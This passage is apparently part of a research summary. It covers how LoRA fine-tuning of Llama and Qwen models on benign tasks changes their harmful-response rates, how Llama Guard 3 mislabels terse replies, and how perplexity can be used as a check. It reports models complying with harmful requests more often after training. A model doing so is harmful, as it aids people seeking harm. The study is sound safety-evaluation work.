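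They used LoRA to train four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on four such tasks. For each one they tried ranks 16 and 64, applied either to the query and value matrices or to every linear layer, and trained for five epochs. They gave the models 1,840 harmful requests from several existing tests and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the responses. The table shows some results for the most accurate version of each model. ARC contains multiple-choice science questions, and Science10k contains harder science questions with written reasoning.

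| Model and training task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Science10k | 48.1% | 74.1% | 5.1% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC | 76.4% | 85.6% | 5.1% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 4B, GSM8K | 57.7% | 72.8% | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3 4B, ARC | 78.2% | 86.9% | 27.0% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, ARC | 86.4% | 91.0% | 6.8% | 35.8% |

Harmful responses increased in 11 of the 16 combinations of model and task. The two largest increases were for the Qwen models trained on ARC, where the correct answer is a single letter. After training, these models gave similarly short answers to the safety questions, which is the format specialization that ProMoT was designed to prevent. Llama Guard 3 labelled many of the single-letter replies unsafe, although a single letter can't help anyone do harm.

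To detect such cases, the researchers measured the perplexity of the responses, which is high when another language model finds the text hard to predict. For a response of *T* tokens,

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t})\right)$$

where *p* is the probability that GPT-2 gives to each token. For Qwen3 4B, the apparent rate of harm rose along with perplexity. The researchers recommend reporting perplexity with every safety score. It won't catch every kind of failure, because text that repeats one phrase over and over is very easy to predict.

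The safety results also depended on the test. After training on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than the original model on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. The models also often complied with a request but gave an answer that Llama Guard 3 did not label harmful. Taraghi and colleagues used one set of requests and measured safe responses rather than refusals, so their ranking of the methods could change with a different test.

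#### Applying this to soft prompts

Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested only LoRA and a variant designed to preserve safety. To extend their approach to soft prompts, a team could train all the methods on GSM8K or Science10k, which require written answers instead of single letters. The team would tune the learning rate, starting vectors and length separately for each method, then compare safety, perplexity and IFEval scores with the soft prompt or adapter attached. It would also report every run that broke down, because a method that often fails is a risk even if its successful runs are safe.

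The methods may not reach the same accuracy, however. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefix-tuning did worse than LoRA on three classification tests, even with a similar number of trained parameters. A team could stop LoRA early to match a soft prompt's accuracy, but this might be unfair to LoRA, because in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments harmful responses generally increased during the first two epochs and then declined. It would be more reliable to save each method's model at several points in training and plot safety against accuracy. The plot would show whether one method was safer at every level of accuracy or only at the point where its training stopped.
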